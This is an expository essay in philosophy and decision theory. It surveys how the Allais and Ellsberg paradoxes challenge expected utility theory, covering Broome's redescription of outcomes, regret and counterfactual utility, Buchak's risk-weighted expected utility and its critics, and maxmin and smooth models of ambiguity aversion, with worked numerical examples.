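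Even cyclic preferences are easy to explain away by distinguishing outcomes more finely. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome imagines Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. If staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, his preferences are not cyclic.

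Including regret in the outcome also creates a technical difficulty. Independence and Savage's postulates apply to every lottery that can be built from the outcomes, so the agent must be able to rank impossible lotteries, such as one that pays "nothing, after passing up a sure million" when nobody has offered her a million.

### When outcomes may count as different

Broome answers that theorists should distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Two bottles of the same wine with different serial numbers count as one outcome when someone is choosing a drink, because nobody has a reason to prefer either number. Maurice may treat his two ways of staying at home as different only if he has good reason to care which trip he turned down. A person who cares about fairness can likewise use it to distinguish outcomes only if it gives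 her a reason to prefer one of them.

Broome's principle keeps the axioms from becoming empty, but they are no longer neutral. Economists often say that the theory takes a person's goals as given and requires only that her preferences fit together. Under Broome's principle, nobody can tell whether they do without first deciding which goals are reasonable. His principle also protects the sure-thing principle from the Allais choices, so the dispute is about whether regret is a good reason for making them. If it is rational to care about having passed up a sure million, choosing A and D is consistent with the sure-thing principle. If it isn't rational to care, the two outcomes are the same and the person has made a mistake.

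Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that taking regret into account can be rational, because people do feel regret and there is nothing irrational in consistently taking a real feeling into account. The economists Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker praised regret theory in 2015 as a bold account of how people choose, but they do not accept it as an account of how people should choose. On this view, a person would do better to get rid of the feeling.

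Both positions are partly right. Someone who gets seasick has a good reason to avoid boats, even if seasickness serves no purpose, but she would gladly take a pill for it and go sailing. Suppose there were a similar pill that prevented regret. If a person would take it and then choose B, regret was a burden she had to manage, and she chose A only because she didn't have the pill. If she would take it and still choose A, avoiding regret was never her main reason.

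She might also refuse the pill because she thinks ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million really is worse, and that her regret is an accurate response to it. This is the position that needs a defence. If the bad ticket comes up, she hasn't discovered a mistake, because she knew about the 1% risk when she chose. Regret over bad luck has no weight in either Hammond's argument for expected utility or Gilboa's test of rationality. She can say she cares about what she gave up as well as what she received, but then she should care about it even if she never finds out what the rejected option would have given her. If she doesn't, she is trying to avoid a bad feeling.

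### Axioms for counterfactual utility

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, make redescription precise. They start with a doctor who may think it worse to cause a patient's death with an experimental drug than to fail to prevent it by using the standard one. That judgement depends on what would have happened under the other treatment, so they define an outcome as the decision together with the results that every available decision would have produced.

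They then apply the four standard axioms to lotteries over these longer outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still holds, so someone who satisfies the axioms maximizes the expected value of a utility function that may depend on what she gave up. Adding a fifth axiom, which makes the results of rejected decisions irrelevant, restores ordinary utility. A weaker alternative lets those results matter, but not how they are correlated with one another. With only two options, this weaker axiom leads to the same choices as some ordinary utility function, but with three or more it need not.

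Koch and colleagues show that when regret is part of the outcome, Bell's regret formula produces the common-ratio pattern without violating independence. In this pattern, people choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. With outcomes described this way, the second pair is no longer the first pair mixed with a common third lottery, because each outcome includes the decision it came from, and the two decisions differ.

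Cycles reappear when outcomes are described only in terms of money. Koch and colleagues consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. Someone who wants only to do better than the lottery she rejected will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, since each has a five in nine chance of beating the next. If the outcomes include what she gave up, her ranking of them contains no cycle, because each comparison takes place in a different situation. But a trader can still get her to swap each lottery for another until she is back where she started. She can be sure of avoiding cycles, whatever the lotteries and however they are correlated, only if what she gave up adds the same amount to the utility of both options, which means regret can never change her choice.

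She can also escape by always comparing her options with one fixed set of lotteries, including those no longer on offer. Her choices are then transitive, but her preference between two lotteries can reverse when a third one changes, even if she could never have chosen it.

A consistent counterfactual utility can also be absurd. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil describe a Russian roulette player who prefers a 1/6 chance of death to a 1/7 chance, because her utility function counts surviving with the safer gun as worth half as much if the riskier gun would have killed her. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers make sense for a judge deciding whether to impose bail, who may care more about the harm that bail causes than about the crimes it prevents. They are right that context matters, but the judge and the roulette player both satisfy the axioms, so a theorist still needs something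 like Broome's principle to distinguish them.

### Pettigrew's redescription of attitudes to risk

Some people who choose A and D would say that feelings play no part in their choice, and that they care how the chances are spread across a lottery. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for such preferences. In it, a risk function determines how much weight to give the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can.

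He wants this because he thinks that the value of an option should be an estimate of the utility it will produce, and that good estimates are averages. Suppose one bet pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays the reverse. Someone whose risk function squares probabilities values each bet at 25, while expected utility theory values each at 50. However the coin lands, her squared errors add up to 6,250, against 5,000 for the orthodox estimates. Buchak replies that this person has not chosen a bad option, since only the numbers she assigns are less accurate, and that she can deny that the value she places on an option is an estimate of this kind.

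Pettigrew's method appears in an earlier version of the argument, the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). Buchak illustrates it with a lottery that has a 30% chance of an outcome with utility 3, a 30% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 6. Squaring the probabilities of getting at least 5 and at least 6 gives the lottery a value of 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14, below its expected utility of 4.8. Pettigrew leaves the probabilities alone and multiplies the utilities by 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4, which gives 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their average, weighted by the original probabilities, is also 4.14. The new utilities apply to the outcomes as results of this lottery, so $50 from a gamble can differ in value from $50 for certain. He compares this to the view, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, that a person may reasonably think a death she causes is worse than the same death caused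 by someone else.

This redescription is informative because the multipliers follow from the risk function and each outcome's place in the lottery. Once we know how someone values sure things and how she weighs risk, we can predict the rest of her choices. Buchak accepts that Pettigrew has answered her objection that no redescription could be both consistent and informative, but she has other objections, including that the new utilities are hard to interpret. In the example, the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from each of the original utilities changes none of the person's preferences, but the new utilities become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the best outcome no longer has the lowest.

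Even if those objections fail, Pettigrew defends orthodoxy by making it permit the choices that Savage thought he had to correct. Someone who chooses A and D for the sake of the guarantee can count as an expected-utility maximizer without changing either choice. A convergence claim based on this version of the theory may be easier to defend, but it no longer implies that she would choose differently after reflection.

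## Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak set out the theory that Pettigrew wanted to absorb in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. She leaves the outcomes as they are and changes how a person adds them up. Someone evaluating a lottery starts with its worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement, and her risk function r determines how much her chance of getting at least that improvement counts. If the outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ, the lottery's value is

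u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r rises from 0 at a probability of 0 to 1 at a probability of 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p for probabilities between 0 and 1, the formula weights each improvement on the worst case by less than its probability. The agent is then cautious even if each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last.

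Ahmed's review *Risk and Rationality*, which shares the book's title, gives an example. You win $1 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $1 if it lands tails, utility equals dollars, and r(p) = p². The toss is worth −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, so you would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. Raising the losing payoff by 67 cents would be enough to make you accept the toss, but the winning payoff would have to rise by $2.

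### The Allais choices again

In Buchak's example, the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². B offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so its risk-weighted expected utility is 0.99² × (1 − 0) + 0.1² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
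| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 |

An expected-utility maximizer with these utilities chooses B and D, while Buchak's agent chooses A and D. In both choices she weighs a 10% chance of going from $1 million to $5 million, which she counts as 0.01, against one more percentage point of chance of getting at least $1 million. That point is worth 0.0199 to her in the first choice, where it raises the chance from 99% to 100%, but only 0.0021 in the second, where it raises the chance from 10% to 11%.

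The exact utilities don't matter much. With r(p) = p², she makes the Allais choices whenever $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to her as $1 million.

Squaring is only an illustration, however, and an extreme one. If utility equals dollars, someone who squares probabilities turns down a coin toss to win $299 or lose $100. Squaring also can't produce the common-ratio pattern, because when both chances of winning fall to a quarter of what they were, both values fall to a sixteenth and the preference stays the same. A milder function, the average of p and p², produces the pattern when the choice is between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, if $3,000 has three-quarters of the utility of $4,000. The reverse pattern that Jain and Nielsen found would need a differently shaped function. The theory can fit either pattern with a suitable r, so it predicts little about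 a person until we know her r.

### From description to advice

The economist John Quiggin published the formula in 1982 under the name "anticipated utility", to describe how people choose. Economists now usually call it rank-dependent utility, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank within the lottery. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, treats Quiggin's and Buchak's theories as formally identical but different in interpretation, since Buchak uses the formula to say which choices are rational. She also extends it from stated probabilities to a person's own degrees of belief.

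Ranking the outcomes keeps the formula from valuing a gamble below its worst outcome. If you instead squared the probability of each outcome separately, an even chance of $100 or $101 would be worth $25 + $25.25 = $50.25, which is less than a certain $100. With the ranked formula it is worth $100.25. Because r always rises with probability, the formula never favours a lottery over one that first-order stochastically dominates it.

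Buchak's case for the theory as advice starts from the idea that decision theory is about instrumental rationality, the choice of means to one's ends. Utilities measure how much a person wants each end, and probabilities measure how likely each act is to achieve it. Buchak thinks these don't settle the choice between an act that guarantees something fairly good and one that might bring something much better. The person must also decide how much to favour the guarantee, which Buchak treats as a judgment about the whole set of possible results. Instrumental rationality requires that improving any possible outcome makes an act better, but Buchak thinks it doesn't require the improvement to count in exact proportion to the outcome's probability.

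An expected-utility theorist needs an argument for proportionality that doesn't rely on independence, which Buchak denies. But Buchak's own requirement for instrumental rationality is weak. She notes that someone who considers only the worst case fails it, because improving the other outcomes would make no difference to him. Easwaran shows that a rule can come very close to this without failing. He lets the weights become infinite, as with r(p) = −log(1 − p), so that the worst outcome takes priority over all the others but every improvement still counts. The resulting rule respects stochastic dominance, and Easwaran argues that it fits Buchak's account of means and ends. Anyone who thinks it unreasonable to give up a fortune of any size for a slightly better minimum must therefore ask more of instrumental rationality than she does.

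Buchak rejects redescription because she thinks utilities, beliefs about likelihood and attitudes to risk each have their own role in choice. You can learn someone's utilities from the gains they would trade for one another, and which of two events they think likelier from which they would rather bet on. You can learn their risk function from how much better an act's other results must be to make up for a worse result in its best event. Buchak objects that Pettigrew's redescription merges utility and attitude to risk into a hybrid that doesn't correspond to any recognizable feature of the person's preferences.

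### How far ahead she has to look

Suppose you can toss two coins, each of which pays $1 on heads, and again utility equals dollars and r(p) = p². Together they give a 75% chance of at least $1 and a 25% chance of $2, so they are worth 0.5625 + 0.0625 = $0.625. You could instead calculate what the gamble is worth after each result of the first toss ($0.25 after tails and $1.25 after heads) and treat those values as the prizes of the first toss. The gamble is then worth 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 = $0.50. Its expected utility is $1 by either method. Because the two methods give different values in Buchak's theory, she holds that the correct calculation uses the outcomes a person values for their own sake.

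Nobody values a million dollars for its own sake, and a life with a million dollars can still go well or badly. The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argue that this undermines Buchak's treatment of the Allais choices. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) explains that they replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities centred on its original value. If the standard deviation of the curves is 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ produces the Allais choices.

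The reason is easiest to see when r(p) = p², because a lottery's value is then the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. (The chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does.) When both draws land on the same prize, spreading that prize into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the average of the worse draw by 0.11. Both draws always land on the same prize with A, but only about 80% of the time with B, so spreading the prizes lowers B's value less. The value of A falls to 0.887 and that of B to 0.900, so she takes B. With Buchak's original numbers, she prefers A only if the standard deviation is below about 0.09. Even a standard deviation of 0.1 would require her to put the chance that her life would go better without the million than with it at less than one in a trillion.

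Buchak first replies that the numbers are unrealistic. If utility follows the logarithm of wealth, anyone who starts with less than about $340,000 values $5 million at less than twice as much as $1 million. Reducing the ratio to 1.3 restores the choice of A and D at a standard deviation of 0.1, although D then beats C by less than 0.00001. She also argues that the curves should be skewed. A million dollars makes disaster less likely without ruling it out, so its curve should have a long tail of bad outcomes, and the curve for winning nothing should have a long tail of good ones. This lets her set the scale of the curves at 0.17, but their standard deviation is only about 0.11, so the prizes are hardly more uncertain than before. She admits that all these models are speculative.

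Buchak's second reply is that people should take thought experiments at face value. Someone deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley can't answer that she would jump onto the tracks herself, and someone considering A should likewise treat the million as a guaranteed good. Buchak points out that people also make the Allais choices when the prizes are grades or health. If the million really is a guaranteed good, the theory captures their reasoning. Otherwise they have misapplied that reasoning, and the theory need not justify their choices. Thoma and Weisberg have since objected to both replies. The second reply protects the theory's logic but limits how much the theory permits in ordinary life, where hardly anything is completely guaranteed.

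An old argument for expected utility is that luck evens out over a long run of gambles. Take a coin toss that wins $2 or loses $1, again with r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars. Buchak's agent values one toss at −$0.25 and refuses it. But she values three independent tosses together at about $0.09, and a hundred at about $41.50, compared with an expected gain of $50. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while her deduction for risk grows only with its square root. She can therefore profit from the long run without maximizing expected utility, as long as she considers the tosses together. But if she ought to consider all the gambles of her life together, her choices about small ones will be close to those of an expected-utility maximizer.

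The philosopher James Joyce objects that someone who maximizes risk-weighted expected utility will lose money when she doesn't consider her bets together. His example is Jacob, who squares probabilities and for whom utility equals dollars. One bookie offers to sell Jacob, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. A second bookie offers to buy the same ticket from him for 50 cents. Jacob would pay at most 0.3² × 100 = 9 cents for the ticket. Selling the ticket without owning one would expose him to a 30% chance of having to pay $1, so he would want at least 51 cents for it. If he considers the offers separately, he therefore refuses both and gives up a certain gain of 40 cents.

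Buchak replies that the value of a bet depends on what Jacob already has. Once he owns the ticket, selling it removes a risk, so he would accept as little as 9 cents. Joyce points out that Jacob never gets that far, because he turns down the first bookie. Buchak answers that Jacob should plan ahead. Each deal alone is worth −1 cent to him and the two together are worth 40 cents, so if he knows about both, he will buy the ticket as the first step. If he doesn't know about the second bookie, he misses the 40 cents, but he never knowingly refuses free money.

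Jacob is therefore not inconsistent, but he still does worse than an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities. She values the ticket at 30 cents whether she is buying or selling, so she buys it for 10 cents and sells it for 50 without needing to know in advance about the second bookie. That counts in favour of the pressure version of the convergence claim, at least for agents who meet many such offers and can't foresee them.

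Joyce also doubts that Buchak has correctly explained the Allais choices. He attributes them to people's tendency to overvalue losses and to let the wording of a problem change what they count as a loss, which both he and Buchak consider irrational. Buchak cites a 2003 study in which Oliver gave 38 people a version of the choices about health. Fourteen chose in Allais's pattern, and seven of those explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three gave a mixture. Seven people are too few to show which reasons are more common, but their answers suggest that the same pair of choices can come from a considered attitude in one person and a mistake in another.

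### The parts of a lottery

Anyone who defends the Allais choices also has to give up a principle that Ahmed calls event-wise dominance. Under this principle, if the possible states of the world are divided into groups and one option is at least as good as another given each group, then it is at least as good overall. In Savage's table, this rules out preferring both A to B and D to C. Buchak accepts only a weaker principle, which applies when one option is at least as good as another in every individual state.

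Ahmed thinks the reasons for accepting the weaker principle are also reasons for accepting the stronger one. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y, and you can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you X on heads and a third prize, Z, on tails. The second gives you Y on heads and Z on tails. It seems obvious to Ahmed that you should choose the first, but Buchak's theory doesn't require it. Let X have a utility of 1 for certain, let Y be an even chance of 3 or 0, and let Z have a utility of 5. If r(p) = p², X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.75. But the first toss is worth 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, and the second is worth 0.5625 × 3 + 0.25 × 2, or about 2.19.

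The preference reverses because Z changes the ranks. When Y is on its own, its bad result gets three times as much weight as its good one. When Z is also possible, both of Y's results rank below Z, and the bad one gets a weight of 0.44 and the good one 0.31. Buchak defends the reversal by arguing that part of an act has no fixed instrumental value apart from the rest of the act, so a preference for X over Y need not carry over when Z is also possible. Allais and Samuelson disagreed on the same point, and someone who sides with Allais has to accept reversals like this one.

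Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that risk-weighted preferences can lead someone making a series of choices to adopt a plan when another available plan would turn out better in every state of the world. Whether this happens depends on how she treats her own future choices.

Briggs also makes the practical objection that Buchak's agents can't simplify their decisions as easily as expected-utility maximizers can. Suppose a frozen yogurt may be cursed and may come with a topping, which may contain an unwelcome additive. Its utility is −50, −30 or −45 if it is cursed and 10, 30 or 15 if it isn't. An expected-utility maximizer can replace the three cursed results with their average. Buchak replies that, if the overall probability of a curse is fixed, her agent can also consider the cursed results separately, because they are all worse than the others. The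 agent can't do the same for yogurts with a topping, because they include both very good and very bad results. Buchak thinks this is sensible, since the curse is what you should be thinking about. Her reply works for the yogurt, but in many decisions no single consideration separates all the good results from all the bad ones.

In *Risk and Rationality*, another review of Buchak's book, Briggs (2015) suggests a compromise that Buchak doesn't endorse. Perhaps there is no single ideal of rationality, and expected utility theory and risk-weighted expected utility theory are useful as different levels of idealization.

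### One risk function for every decision

A risk function can explain caution about small sums without implying absurd caution about large ones. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected-utility maximizer would refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large. Buchak's agent need not. If her utility equals dollars and r(0.5) = 0.47, she refuses the small bet but accepts an even chance of winning $1,150 or losing $1,000. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt thinks Rabin's result is less damaging than it looks for one person at one time, because she may not be so cautious at every level of wealth. He says he would take the small bet if he had another $100,000.

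Armendt's main question is why a rational person must have the same risk function for every decision. He compares two gambles with the same probabilities. In the first, she gains or loses 10 units of utility, worth about as much as an unexpected $100. In the second, she gains or loses a billion units, and the loss is something like a slow death by torture. If she is more cautious about the second gamble, the shape of her utility curve can't explain it, because the payoffs are already in units of utility. Buchak's theory allows her any of a wide range of risk functions, but she must use the same one for both gambles. Armendt compares this to a law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, as long as they always do it in the same way.

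According to Armendt, Buchak answers that having different risk functions for different kinds of gamble would threaten her axiom that a person can compare any two gambles, and would leave us wondering why different norms apply to different kinds. He replies that a single norm could allow a person's caution to vary with the stakes. This objection is awkward for Buchak because she justifies the risk function as the person's own judgment about how to trade security against opportunity, so she needs to explain why that judgment should not be allowed to depend on the stakes. Defenders of expected utility can't make much use of the objection, since their theory allows only r(p) = p.

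Armendt raises a similar question about gains and losses. People tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain, as when they buy lottery tickets, but avoid a small chance of a loss, as when they buy insurance. No single risk function can capture both these habits and people's usual choices when the chances are larger, and Buchak doesn't try to account for the habits. Armendt suggests that if it is rational for a person to care about her strategy as a whole, it may also be rational for her to care about where she starts from, even if it is irrational to let the wording of a problem determine her starting point.

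### Valuing the chances themselves

The philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley agree with Buchak that a rational person can make the Allais choices, but they don't think this calls for a third attitude alongside belief and desire. On their account, people have desires about chances as well as prizes, so a 99% chance of a million dollars can itself have a utility. Ordinary expected utility theory assumes that once you know whether you won, you don't care what your chance was. Stefánsson and Bradley deny that rationality requires this. Someone may want to raise her chance of winning from 99% to 100% more than she wants to raise it from 10% to 11%, so she can choose A and D while maximizing the expected value of everything she cares about.

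This makes it easier to understand people who say they dislike danger itself. It also has the same problem as redescription, because a theorist who can assign any value to any chance can fit any set of choices. Buchak's theory is more restrictive, since one risk function has to fit all of a person's choices. The two accounts also differ about someone who chose A and now has her million. On Buchak's account, the guarantee was a good way of getting the money but adds nothing to the money's value afterwards. On Stefánsson and Bradley's account, she may have wanted the guarantee for its own sake, in which case a million won on a 10% chance would not have given her everything she wanted.

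## Ellsberg's urns and theories of ambiguity aversion

People facing the Allais choices are told the probabilities, but people betting on a horse race or an election are not. Savage's theory infers a person's probabilities from her bets. If she prefers a bet that pays $100 if Horse 1 wins to one that pays $100 if Horse 2 wins, she must think Horse 1 is more likely to win. If all her choices obey Savage's postulates, they reveal one probability for each event. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) used two thought experiments about urns to argue that the bets of many reasonable people don't reveal such probabilities.

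### Bets that no probabilities fit

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. You choose between the first two bets below and then, separately, between the last two, before drawing one ball at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
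| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer betting on red to betting on black, and betting on black-or-yellow to betting on red-or-yellow. In each case they choose the bet whose probability of winning they know. Red wins with probability 1/3 and black-or-yellow with probability 2/3, while the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and that of red-or-yellow anything from 1/3 to 1.

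Suppose such a person had probabilities r, b and y for the three colours. Preferring red to black would mean r > b. Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow would mean b + y > r + y, so b > r, contradicting r > b. How much she values $100 makes no difference, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing. The table has the same structure as the horse race, with yellow in place of Horse 3, so her preferences violate the sure-thing principle.

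Ellsberg's other example has two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the other holds 50 of each. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with 50 of each. If their bets revealed probabilities, red and black in the unknown urn would each have a probability below 1/2, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. A small minority prefers the unknown urn for both colours, which violates the axioms in the opposite direction.

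These people strictly prefer the known odds and are not just breaking ties. Ellsberg reported that many still preferred the known urn when it held 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones, and still bet on red in the three-colour urn after he removed a red ball. They were only slightly less reluctant to bet on the unknown urn when he let them draw two or four balls from it first.

The theories that accommodate the Allais choices don't accommodate Ellsberg's if the person has a single probability for each colour. In Buchak's theory, a bet with two prizes is worth more when its chance of winning is higher, so the person would rank these bets as an expected-utility maximizer does. Regret theory compares the bets colour by colour. In each choice, both bets pay the same on yellow, so yellow causes no regret, and the two choices are otherwise the same.

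### People who kept their choices

Ellsberg asked his readers to reconsider their choices, and said that those who did rarely changed them. He had tried the urns on colleagues "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu obeyed the axioms, or said they would. The economist Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa, who replied to Ellsberg with an argument about a coin toss, tended to violate them and then feel guilty. Others were sad to find themselves in conflict with the axioms but decided to keep their preferences.

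This is weak evidence about people in general, because Ellsberg gave no counts and his colleagues were not a random sample. But it shows that someone who understands the axioms thoroughly can still reject them, and Ellsberg himself is the best example. He thought the axioms sound in most situations, knew which one he was breaking, wrote out his opponents' objections and still endorsed his choices after reflection.

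Ellsberg also listed Savage among those who persisted, but said he had been reluctant to test Savage again. Savage had publicly corrected his Allais choices, but he never published a reply to Ellsberg. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, found no denial in Savage's letters that he had violated his own axioms, even when his closest ally, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, asked him about it. Savage told de Finetti in 1962 that there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's position, although he thought Ellsberg was blind to parts of the problem and had trouble thinking clearly about it himself.

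Savage was less encouraging to the economist William Fellner, who had made a similar criticism. Savage wrote that Ellsberg's ideas were no advance for his own purpose of saying how people should decide. Yet he admitted that his assumptions were partly unsatisfactory. He said he didn't know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones and would welcome a better system. Zappia concludes that methodological caution held Savage back more than disagreement did. That may be right, but Savage only failed to deny the violation, which is weaker than endorsing it.

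### Rules for choosing without a single probability

Ellsberg thought his violators were responding to how much they trusted their own estimates. Someone may judge black and yellow equally likely and still think that judgement worth little. He proposed that she gives each bet the value

ρ × (expected utility on her best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility that seems reasonable)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures her confidence in the estimate. Let the prize have utility 6 and let ρ = 1/4. If any mix of black and yellow seems possible to her, red is worth 2 and black is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.5. Black-or-yellow is worth 4 and red-or-yellow is worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. She makes the usual choices. If a sample from the urn raises ρ to 3/4, black rises to 1.5 and red-or-yellow to 3.5, and with complete confidence she maximizes expected utility. Ellsberg called this conservatism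 and distinguished it from pessimism, because she doesn't actually expect the worst.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied the kind of axioms Savage had asked for. In their theory, maxmin expected utility, the agent has a set C of probability assignments and values an option f at

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

If C contains every mix the urn could hold and the prize has utility 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, since there may be no black balls. A bet on black-or-yellow is worth 2/3 and a bet on red-or-yellow is worth 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. The agent obeys independence when she mixes options with a sure thing, but may violate it when she mixes them with other options. Another axiom expresses her caution by requiring that, if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of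 them at least as much as either. For example, bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0, but a half-and-half mixture of them pays 1/2 on either colour, so it is worth 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

The rule is extreme when applied to every possible mix. If the urn held one red ball and 60 black or yellow ones, she would still bet on red. Ellsberg had already objected that looking only at the worst case ignores whatever evidence the person has. But the set of mixes is subjective, and the axioms allow a smaller one. If she assumes that between 20 and 40 of the balls are black, a bet on black is worth 2/9 and a bet on red-or-yellow 5/9. She still makes the usual choices, but she would switch to black if there were fewer than 20 red balls. A smaller set may mean that she has better evidence or that she is less cautious.

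The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, separates the two. The agent gives each possible composition of the urn a weight μ, works out the bet's expected utility for each composition, applies a function φ to each result, and takes the weighted average:

V(f) = μ₁φ(EU₁) + μ₂φ(EU₂) + …

The weights express her beliefs, and the curvature of φ expresses her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she maximizes expected utility. If φ is concave, she dislikes bets whose expected utility varies with the urn's composition, just as a concave utility function for money makes people dislike gambles.

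Suppose φ is the square root and she thinks the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. A bet on red then has a value of √(1/3) = 0.577, and a bet on black has a value of 0.5 × √(2/3) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.408, the same as a bet with a known 1/6 chance of winning. The table converts each rule's values into known chances in this way. The last column gives the smallest number of red balls, with the 60 unknown balls unchanged, at which the agent still prefers betting on red to betting on black.

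| Rule | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow | Fewest red balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, black and yellow equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 31 |
| Smooth model, as above | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 16 |
| Ellsberg's rule, ρ = 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Maxmin, every mix possible | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

As φ becomes more sharply curved, the smooth model approaches maxmin over the compositions that have positive weight. The model is also easier to attack because it gives the agent explicit weights for the compositions. Averaging black's chance over the compositions with those weights gives exactly 1/3, so an expected-utility theorist will ask why she doesn't use that number. To defend her choice, she has to treat a chance that depends on an unknown composition differently from a plain chance of the same size, which means rejecting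 the assumption that a lottery over lotteries is equivalent to a simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.

### From imprecise beliefs to cautious choices

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) give the best-known normative defence of these theories in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* They argue that without information any choice of a single probability is arbitrary, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend to know. A person's choices should be consistent, as Savage's axioms require, but she should also be able to justify the beliefs behind them. When evidence is scarce she can't fully do both, and they compare the resulting compromise to a moral dilemma. In *Rationality of belief* (2012), they add that satisfying the axioms isn't enough for beliefs to be rational, since someone certain of his own genius can obey every axiom and take each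 failed exam as evidence that his examiners are incompetent.

This argument is stronger for the chance of a major war in the next ten years than for the urn. Nothing distinguishes black from yellow in the urn, so there is at least a reason to treat them as equally likely. We have no similar reason for choosing a probability of war. Savage once gave nearly the same example, telling de Finetti that he could judge the likelihood of total war in the near future only with "ample uncertainty".

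Gilboa and colleagues also think the axioms are more compelling when the states of the world are naturally given, like the colour of a ball, than when an analyst has to construct them. Suppose a patient must choose between two treatments. Each state specifies whether each treatment would cure her, so there are four states and 16 ways of assigning cure or no cure to them. Savage's framework requires her to rank all 16, although only two correspond to treatments she can have. Her preferences among the other 14 are hard to take seriously as a source of probabilities.

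If this is right, beliefs may be imprecise, but it does not follow that someone with imprecise beliefs should be cautious. Ellsberg pointed out that she could judge each bet by its best reasonable expectation instead of its worst, which leads to the minority's choices, or average over the reasonable probabilities, which leads to no violation of expected utility. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in the 1980s that she should prefer one option to another only if it is better under every probability she takes seriously. If she takes every possible mix of balls seriously, she has no preference between red and black, or between the other two bets, so her preferences violate completeness but still satisfy independence.

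Imprecise beliefs also affect the prices at which someone will trade. De Finetti assumed that a person has a single price at which she would either buy or sell a bet. The statistician Cedric Smith showed in 1961 that she can have a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling, and refuse to trade in between, without exposing herself to a set of bets on which she is sure to lose. If a ticket pays $1 when the ball is black and utility equals dollars, she might buy it only for nothing and sell it only for 67 cents or more. This gap can lead her to turn down favorable bets when they are offered separately. She would refuse a ticket on black for 30 cents and a ticket on yellow for 30 cents, though together they cost 60 cents and have an expected payoff of 67 cents whatever the urn contains. Savage took Smith's approach seriously but complained that upper and lower probabilities "at least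 double the vagueness that they intended to alleviate". The urn's contents fix the limits for black at 0 and 2/3, but someone who can't put a single probability on war will find it no easier to justify an upper and a lower one.

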